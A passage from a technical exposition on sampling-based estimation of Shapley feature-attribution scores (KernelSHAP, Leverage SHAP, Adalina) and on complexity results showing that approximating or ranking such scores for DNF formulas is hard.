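Each additional binary digit of accuracy requires four times as many draws. The running time is therefore polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of correct digits. This is compatible with a #P-hardness theorem, which concerns computing all the digits exactly.

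Choosing coalitions more cleverly does not remove this limit. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) cites a proof that a randomized algorithm cannot reliably achieve an error smaller than every inverse polynomial if its only information about the game is the sampled values of polynomially many coalitions.

### Drawing from the right distribution

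Hoeffding's bound limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the expected value of the quantity we sample. To estimate baseline scores, we only need to sample random feature orderings, because the reference input supplies the values of absent features. For interventional scores, we also need to sample inputs from the population, either by picking random rows of a data set or, when features are independent, by drawing each feature separately.

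Estimating conditional scores by sampling requires drawing the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this means estimating conditional expectations in as many dimensions as there are features. As with surrogate models, an error of up to $\eta$ in the value function can change the scores by up to $2\eta$. Sampling adds an error of $\varepsilon$, so the total error can reach $\varepsilon+2\eta$. Drawing more samples reduces only $\varepsilon$.

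For the ten loan applicants, sampling as if the features were independent gives home ownership a score near 0 instead of the correct 0.15. After a million draws, the confidence interval would be very narrow and exclude 0.15.

For some distributions, we can draw the completions exactly. Under naive Bayes, we use Bayes' rule to compute the distribution of the central feature given the known ones, draw its value, and then draw the remaining features independently given that value. For a data set, we pick a random row among those that match the known features. In a hidden Markov model, we draw the hidden states one step at a time from their conditional distribution and then fill in the missing features. Exact conditional scores are hard to compute for each of these distributions, but an additive approximation takes polynomial time.

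### Estimating all the scores by regression

A model run in the ordering method contributes to at most two of the recorded changes. Regression makes each run count towards all $n$ scores. It relies on a result published by Charnes and co-workers in 1988, which identifies the Shapley values as the best additive approximation to the value function. Among all numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the Shapley values minimize

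$$\sum_{S\ne\emptyset,N}w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}a_j\Big)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom ns\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The lender who requires an income and either a home or a guarantor uses three features, so all the weights are 1/6. By symmetry, the home and the guarantor get the same baseline score $a$, and income gets $1-2a$. The six squares add up to $(1-2a)^2+8a^2$, which is smallest at $a=1/6$. This gives the familiar scores of 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the home and the guarantor.

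KernelSHAP evaluates $v$ on a random sample of coalitions, chosen with probabilities proportional to $w$, and solves the regression on that sample. It worked well in practice for years without a guarantee for any finite sample size. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) showed that its estimates converge to the true scores as the sample grows. The paper also introduced an unbiased version that was easier to analyse, but found that it converged more slowly than the original.

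*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) obtained a guarantee by changing the sampling probabilities. Statistical leverage scores measure how much a regression depends on each data point, and sampling in proportion to them is a standard way to shrink a large regression. Computing them for $2^n-2$ coalitions would normally take exponential time, but Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore samples every coalition size equally often. With 100 features, KernelSHAP, by contrast, samples coalitions of size 1 about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50.

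Their theorem measures error by the quality of the fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted sum of squares is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times its minimum, after an expected

$$O\Big(n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\Big)$$

evaluations of $v$. A corollary turns this into a bound on the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ themselves:

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

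Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of the whole list of scores, and $\gamma$ compares what the best additive approximation misses with what it captures. For the lending example, $\gamma=2$. On four small data sets, Musco and Witter found median values of $\gamma$ between 0.14 and 0.40.

This bounds the error relative to the whole list of scores, not to each score. If one score is 0.5, the rest are around 0.001 and $\varepsilon\gamma$ is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.05, about 50 times each of the small scores. $\gamma$ can also be enormous. If $v$ is 1 for a single coalition of 25 out of 50 features and 0 for all others, $\gamma$ is about $10^{14}$. Musco and Witter use games of this kind to explain why a multiplicative guarantee for every score is NP-hard to achieve.

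They tested the method on eight data sets with tree models, whose exact scores were available for comparison. Its mean squared error was on average half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. On the data set with the largest errors, $10n$ evaluations gave a typical error of about 12% of the norm of the score vector. Much of the accuracy came from paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. Pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more.

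Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP itself. They bound the Euclidean distance directly. Let $R$ be $n$ times the minimum of the weighted sum of squares. With leverage score sampling, the distance is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

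$$O\Big(\frac{nR}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+n\log\frac n\delta\Big)$$

evaluations. KernelSHAP's own probabilities need at most an additional factor of $\log n$, and for some models they need fewer evaluations than leverage scores do.

Users cannot calculate this bound for their own model, because $R$ depends on the values of all $2^n$ coalitions. Chen and colleagues suggest a heuristic that compares two runs. The distance between the estimates from a run with 1,000 evaluations and one with 100,000 is roughly the error of the smaller run. Since the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, a tenth of that distance is a reasonable estimate of the larger run's error.

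Both theorems assume that each evaluation returns $v(S)$ exactly. That takes one model run for baseline scores and 100 runs for interventional scores with 100 background rows. In the interventional case, the guarantee applies only to the scores for those rows, not to the scores for the whole population. When Musco and Witter added random noise to $v(S)$, at low and moderate noise levels Leverage SHAP remained the most accurate of the three methods they compared, but at high levels the noise accounted for most of the error.

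### Recent improvements

The bounds of Chen and colleagues grow like $1/\delta$, so lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the main term by 50. Other analyses had the milder $\log(1/\delta)$ but bounded each score separately, which added a factor of $\log n$. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, avoid both by bounding the error of the whole list at once. If $v(S)$ always lies between $-C$ and $C$, their estimator achieves a Euclidean distance below $\varepsilon$ with at most

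$$\frac{4nDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$$

evaluations, where $D$ is a constant that stays below $\pi^2$ for the Shapley value. The memory it needs grows only linearly with $n$.

For outputs between 0 and 1, we can subtract 1/2 from every output without changing any score, so $C=1/2$. With 50 features, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 then takes about 14 million evaluations. To guarantee the same distance, the ordering method would need every score to be within $0.01/\sqrt{50}$, which takes about 390 million runs by the earlier formula.

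Subtracting 1/2 is a simple case of the idea behind the Adalina algorithm. The estimator's mean squared error grows with the average of $v(S)^2$, so it helps to subtract a function whose own Shapley values are all zero. Adalina fits such a function while it samples. Li and colleagues also explain that paired sampling reduces their estimator's mean squared error whenever the product of $v(S)$ and the complement's value is positive on average, as it nearly always is when the values are probabilities.

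Their theorem also assumes $v(S)$ is computed exactly. But the proof only requires each sampled term to be bounded and correct on average, so it should still work if we replace $v(S)$ with the model's output on one random completion and estimate $v(\emptyset)$ separately.

| Method | What the guarantee bounds | Cost | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | error of every score | $(n+1)\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$ model runs | random completions are enough |
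| Leverage SHAP | weighted sum of squares, relative to its minimum | $O\big(n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\big)$ evaluations | exact |
| KernelSHAP | Euclidean distance | $O\big(n\log n\,\big(\frac{R}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+\log\frac n\delta\big)\big)$ evaluations | exact |
| Adalina | Euclidean distance | $O\big(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\big)$ evaluations | exact and bounded |

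Exact algorithms can also make sampling more efficient. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines sampling with a fitted model $g$, such as boosted trees, whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Shapley values are linear, so those of $v$ are the sum of those of $g$ and those of the remainder $v-g$. Only the values of $v-g$ need to be estimated by sampling.

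If the remainder never exceeds 0.1 in size, its changes lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and Hoeffding's formula requires 25 times fewer draws than before. A poor fit makes the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average. Explaining only a surrogate would leave an error that no amount of sampling removes. In experiments on eight data sets, the method's error was up to 2.6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

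### Separating close scores

People often read an explanation as a ranking, so they need to know which of two features has the higher score. We can estimate the difference between the scores of features $a$ and $b$ directly. Pairing each ordering with the one that swaps $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\phi_a-\phi_b=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{a,b\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big(v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})\big)$$

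The weights add up to 1. One draw therefore consists of a random coalition of the other features and a random completion, and it compares the output when we know $a$ with the output when we know $b$. The result lies between −1 and 1. If the true gap is $g$, the average has the wrong sign with probability at most $e^{-mg^2/2}$, so $(2/g^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ draws are enough:

| Gap between the scores | Draws for 95% confidence in the order |
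|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 |
| 0.001 | 6 million |
| 0.0001 | 600 million |

In general, a method that only runs the model needs at least on the order of $1/g^2$ runs to tell which of two features has the higher score when the scores differ by about $g$. Suppose the output is 0 unless exactly one of the features $a$ and $b$ is known. For each coalition that contains $b$ but not $a$, the output is fixed in advance at 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. For each coalition that contains $a$ but not $b$, it is fixed by tossing a biased coin that gives 1 with probability either $\frac12+g$ or $\frac12-g$. With enough other features, the scores of $a$ and $b$ differ by almost exactly $g$, and the direction of the bias determines which is higher. Each run reveals at most one toss, and finding the direction of the bias takes on the order of $1/g^2$ tosses.

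*Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves a weaker lower bound, of order $1/\varepsilon$, on the number of queries needed to estimate Banzhaf values to within $\varepsilon$. In the proof, a player matters only in a small, random set of coalitions, so each query finds one of them with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, estimation requires at least 45 queries.

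Particular models can require far fewer draws than the worst case. In the smoothed lending model, the home and the guarantor have probability scores of 0.085 and 0.083, with a gap of 0.0025 before rounding. The general formula gives about 950,000 draws for this gap. But if both runs in a draw use the same completion, their outputs never differ by more than 0.007, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires only 43 draws. Estimating the two scores from separate samples would take about 66,000 draws for each, because the noise in the two estimates would no longer cancel.

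A complete ranking is reliable only if there are enough draws to tell the two closest scores apart. If 50 scores are scattered at random between 0 and 0.5, the closest two typically differ by about 0.0002, and telling them apart can take 150 million draws. The order of the largest scores may be clear after a few thousand draws, while the order of the lower scores still changes from one run to the next.

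When two scores are exactly equal, as they are for the home and the guarantor under the lender's original rule, no number of draws can prove the tie. Software that sorts the estimates will still usually rank one above the other. A sampled ranking should therefore include confidence intervals for the differences between scores, and list two features as tied when the interval for their difference includes 0.

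## When is even an approximation or a ranking provably hard?

For any model that runs quickly, sampling can estimate baseline or interventional scores to within a fixed distance. Assuming a standard conjecture, Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate scores to within a fixed percentage, even for formulas that are just an OR of pairs of features. Under the same conjecture, they also proved that no such algorithm can always tell which of two features has the higher score.

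### Counting has a percentage guarantee

An FPRAS for Shapley scores is a randomized algorithm $A$ that takes a model, an instance, a feature $i$ and an error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Its output satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|A-\phi_i|\le\varepsilon\,|\phi_i|\big)\ge\tfrac34$$

and its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in $1/\varepsilon$. Taking the median of repeated runs brings the probability of success as close to 1 as we like.

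Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) exactly is #P-hard, but Karp, Luby and Madras published a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) for the count in 1989. DNF formulas therefore looked like good candidates for efficient approximation of Shapley values.

An AND of 50 variables is true for only about one assignment in $10^{15}$, so testing random assignments would rarely find one that satisfies it. Their approach instead samples pairs of one of the formula's ANDs (a term) and an assignment that satisfies it. The total number of pairs is easy to compute, since a term with $k$ of the $n$ variables has $2^{n-k}$ satisfying assignments. To avoid counting an assignment twice, the approach accepts a pair only if its term is the first one that the assignment satisfies. With $m$ terms, at least $1/m$ of the pairs are accepted, so a polynomial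 number of samples is enough to estimate the accepted share to within any chosen percentage.

In ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$, the first term has two satisfying assignments and the second has four. Five of the six pairs are acceptable, which matches the formula's five satisfying assignments.

### Scores of DNF formulas have none

Arenas and colleagues show that Shapley scores are different, using the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a DNF formula $\varphi$ is true under every assignment.

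Add a new feature $x$ to form the classifier $\varphi$ OR $x$, and let all inputs be equally likely. Choose any instance with $x=1$. Once we know $x$, the output is certain to be 1. Before that, the output is 0 only if $x$ is 0 and $\varphi$ is false, so adding $x$ to a set $S$ of known features raises the value by

$$\tfrac12\Pr(\varphi\text{ is false}\mid S)$$

If $\varphi$ is always true, every such change is 0, so the score of $x$ is 0. If some assignment makes $\varphi$ false, the change is positive for the empty set and nonnegative for every other set, so the score is positive.

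An estimate within 99% of a score of 0 must be exactly 0, and an estimate within 99% of a positive score must be positive. Checking whether the estimate is 0 therefore solves the coNP-complete problem with probability at least 3/4. Every problem in NP would then be in BPP, the class of problems that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve with a small probability of error. Unless NP is contained in BPP, this rules out an FPRAS and any polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a fixed percentage error below 100%.

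Arenas and colleagues state the assumption as NP ≠ RP, where RP is the class of problems with a randomized polynomial-time algorithm whose "yes" answers are always correct. This is equivalent to NP not being contained in BPP.

The scores in this proof can be extremely small. If only one assignment of 50 variables makes $\varphi$ false, and the instance differs from that assignment in every variable, the score of $x$ is about $9\times10^{-18}$.

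### Pairs of features are enough

That proof needs negations, because a DNF formula without them is false when every variable is 0, so it is trivial to decide whether the formula is always true. Arenas and colleagues therefore use a different problem for formulas with no negations and at most two variables per term.

A clique in a graph is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. The empty set and single nodes count as cliques. Given a graph $G$, let $\theta_G$ be the formula with one variable per node and a term ($a$ AND $b$) for every pair of unconnected nodes $a$ and $b$. An assignment makes $\theta_G$ false exactly when the nodes it sets to 1 form a clique.

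Now explain the output of $\theta_G$ OR $x$ for the input with all ones. By the same reasoning as before, the score of $x$ is a weighted count of the cliques in $G$:

$$\phi_x=\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\cdot\frac{c(S)}{2^{\,n-|S|}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $S$ runs over all sets of nodes, and $c(S)$ is the number of cliques that contain $S$.

It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of $m$ nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most $m/3$ nodes. This follows from the PCP theorem, a central result on the difficulty of approximation. The number of cliques may not differ much between the two kinds of graph, so the proof first increases the difference. It replaces each node with $r$ copies, connects the copies of each node to one another, and connects copies of different nodes if the original nodes were connected. A clique of $\ell$ nodes then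 produces $(2^r-1)^\ell$ cliques.

Two graphs with five nodes show the effect of making ten copies of each node. One has no edges, and the other has a triangle and two isolated nodes:

| | No edges | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Cliques in the original graph | 6 | 10 |
| Cliques after copying | 5,116 | about 1.07 billion |
| Score of $x$ after copying | $5.5\times10^{-14}$ | $2.3\times10^{-8}$ |

The proof uses $n^2$ copies of each node, so for large enough graphs, the scores in the two cases differ by more than any constant factor. Even an estimate with a 99% error would distinguish the two cases and so solve an NP-hard problem.

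Swapping the labels 0 and 1 negates every variable in these formulas, and negating a formula only reverses the signs of its scores. The result therefore also covers formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF) with two variables per clause, whether the variables are all negated or all unnegated.

### Why a good average does not give a good score

When features are independent, computing exact scores is equivalent to computing exact average outputs. This equivalence does not extend to approximation, since the scores for a DNF formula have no FPRAS even though its average output has one.

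One reason is that a score is a difference of averages. Suppose two averages are 0.80 and 0.79, and we estimate each to within 1%. The first estimate can be anywhere from 0.792 to 0.808, and the second from 0.782 to 0.798. The true difference is 0.01, but the estimated difference can be anywhere from −0.006 to 0.026, so it can even have the wrong sign.

The formula $\varphi$ OR $x$ is an extreme case. The FPRAS estimates the fraction of assignments that make $\varphi$ true, but the score depends on the fraction that make it false. If $\varphi$ is false for one assignment in $10^{15}$, then 1 is an excellent estimate of the first fraction, but subtracting it from 1 gives an estimate of 0 for the second.

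The other reason is that small errors in the averages can grow greatly when we solve the linear system that Van den Broeck and colleagues use to recover the sums over subsets of each size. For example, if a model always outputs 1 and has ten features besides the one we are scoring, the sum for the full set of ten features is exactly 1. If we compute that sum from the averages at $z=0,1,\dots,10$, and each average is off by up to 1%, the result can be off by more than 1,300.

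Quadrature replaces the linear system with an integral but still requires subtracting one average from the other. For a DNF formula, we can approximate the integral of each average to within any chosen percentage, but the difference between the two integrals is still hard to approximate.

Percentage errors can also carry over in the opposite direction, from scores to averages, if all the scores have the same sign. For a formula without negations that is false on the all-zero input, the scores for that input are never positive, and they sum to minus the average output. Adding up estimates that are each within 1% therefore gives the average to within 1%. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) applies this idea to a Shapley-based measure for database queries, using scores that sum to the size of a graph's smallest vertex cover (a set of nodes that touches every edge). That size is hard to approximate, so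 the scores are too.

### Which of two features scores higher?

Many users only want to know which features matter most, but for DNF formulas with negations, comparing two scores is no easier than estimating them. Suppose the classifier is $\varphi$ OR $x$, where $\varphi$ is such a formula and $x$ does not appear in it. A feature $y$ that the classifier ignores scores 0, and $x$ scores higher than $y$ exactly when $\varphi$ is false for some assignment.

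Arenas and colleagues prove that comparing scores is hard for formulas without negations whose terms can have up to three variables. If a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could make these comparisons with few errors, NP would equal RP.

The proof shows that an algorithm for comparing scores could also approximate them. Let $G$ and $H$ be two graphs with the same nodes, and consider

$$(\theta_H\text{ AND }x)\ \text{OR}\ (\theta_G\text{ AND }y)$$

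Attaching $x$ or $y$ to every term gives a DNF formula with three variables per term. The instance has $x=y=0$ and every other feature equal to 1. The score of $y$ minus the score of $x$ then equals the weighted clique count of $G$ minus that of $H$. Deciding which feature scores higher is therefore the same as deciding which graph has the larger count.

We can now compare $G$ with a series of graphs whose counts are easy to compute. Each consists of one clique and $t$ isolated nodes, with $t$ running from 2 to $n$. (The proof only uses graphs $G$ with at least two isolated nodes.) As $t$ increases, each count is smaller than the previous one, but at least three-eighths of it. The comparisons show which two neighbouring counts the count of $G$ lies between, and the midpoint of those two is within 90% of the correct value. The clique argument has already ruled out such an approximation.

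A correct ranking of all the features would give the result of every comparison between them, so no efficient method can always produce such a ranking if NP ≠ RP. The same applies to a method that returns the top $k$ features for any $k$ the user chooses, because running it for every $k$ gives the full ranking.

Sampling can still give a slightly weaker guarantee about the list. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score, no feature left off the list scores more than $2\varepsilon$ higher than a feature on it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, someone reading the main reasons for a loan rejection can be confident that any omitted reason is at most 0.02 more important than a listed one.

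### Networks and voting ensembles

Arenas and colleagues prove their results for formulas. Because a score depends only on the function a model computes, the results extend to any class of models that can express these formulas compactly.

Voting forests are one example, because the construction that turned a CNF formula into a forest also works for a DNF formula. It uses one tree per term, and the extra trees always vote 1 instead of 0. Bassan and colleagues show that ensembles of small neural networks or linear classifiers can also express any DNF formula. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* encodes CNF formulas in shallow binarized networks. All of these encodings rule out percentage guarantees and reliable comparisons as well as exact computation.

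A simpler argument proves hardness for baseline scores. In the voting forests that Marzouk and colleagues construct, an extra feature has a positive score if a given formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. An estimate guaranteed to be within a given percentage of the true score would distinguish the two cases, and so would comparing the extra feature's score with that of a feature the forest ignores. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* makes a similar point about weighted voting games, where deciding whether a player's Shapley value is 0 is already hard.

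These are worst-case results, so they do not show that forests or networks trained on real data have scores this small or this close together. Decision trees and ensembles that average their trees' outputs are not affected, because their interventional scores can be computed exactly.

### When small scores cannot occur

As in the game of sharing goods, percentage guarantees are possible when a nonzero score can't be very small. Take a formula without negations and with at most two variables per term, but use the baseline value function, with an instance of all ones and a reference input of all zeros. Suppose ($a$ AND $b$) is a term, and neither variable is a term by itself. If $b$ comes first in a random ordering and $a$ second, which happens with probability $1/(n(n-1))$, then $a$ changes the output from 0 to 1. So any feature that affects the output has a score of at least $1/(n(n-1))$.

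With 50 features, the smallest possible nonzero score is 1/2,450, so an additive error of at most a tenth of that puts the estimate of any nonzero score within 10% of its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.1 billion draws are enough to achieve this for one feature with 95% confidence, and the number grows only polynomially with $n$. Kara and colleagues' equivalence with counting implies that exact baseline scores remain #P-hard for these formulas.

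The choice of value function therefore affects approximation as well as exact computation. Under the uniform distribution, the interventional score is the average of the baseline scores over all reference inputs. In the clique proof, $\theta_G$ is true for nearly all reference inputs, and $x$ contributes nothing for those inputs. The interventional score of $x$ can therefore be exponentially small even though each nonzero baseline score is reasonably large.

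The lower bound on baseline scores is a special case of a result about databases. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) treats the facts in a database as players and a yes-or-no query as the value function. If the query never needs more than $k$ facts to make it true, and there are $m$ players, every nonzero score is at least $1/(m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1))$. Sampling therefore gives an FPRAS for any fixed query of this kind, even when computing exact scores is #P-hard.

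*The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that allowing negation can remove this lower bound. Allowing a query to depend on arbitrarily many facts can also remove it. *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022) studies queries that search a graph for paths matching given patterns. The scores have an FPRAS if each non-redundant pattern allows only finitely many label sequences. Otherwise, no percentage guarantee is possible unless NP is contained in BPP.

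Less is known about ranking database facts. In *The Shapley Value in Database Management*, Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024) note that ranking by Shapley value has not been formally studied, and that it could turn out to be easier than approximation for some queries. For the related Banzhaf value, *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, ranking is easy exactly when computing exact values is easy, for basic queries that use each table only once. The hardness proof, like that of Arenas and colleagues, turns a ranking algorithm into an approximation algorithm.

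Some other games have an FPRAS for similar reasons. In a supermodular game, a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, so it is largest when the player comes last. If the game is also monotone, no contribution is negative, so the player's score is at least $1/n$ of that largest contribution. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) uses an FPRAS for such games, which it credits to Liben-Nowell and co-workers. *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) gives one for games in which players form pairs and each pair has a value, although these games are not supermodular. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) gives one for the savings from sharing a network. The simplest version of that scheme uses a sample size that grows with the sixth power of the number of players.

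Classifiers often fail the supermodular condition. Under the lender's rule, for example, owning a home adds nothing once the applicant has an income and a guarantor.

Arenas and colleagues leave open whether DNF scores have an FPRAS when the features follow the empirical distribution of a data set. They also ask for a natural class of classifiers whose scores are hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate to within a percentage, or easy to compare. Baseline scores for the two-variable formulas can be approximated this way, but Arenas and colleagues ask about scores that average over a distribution of inputs.
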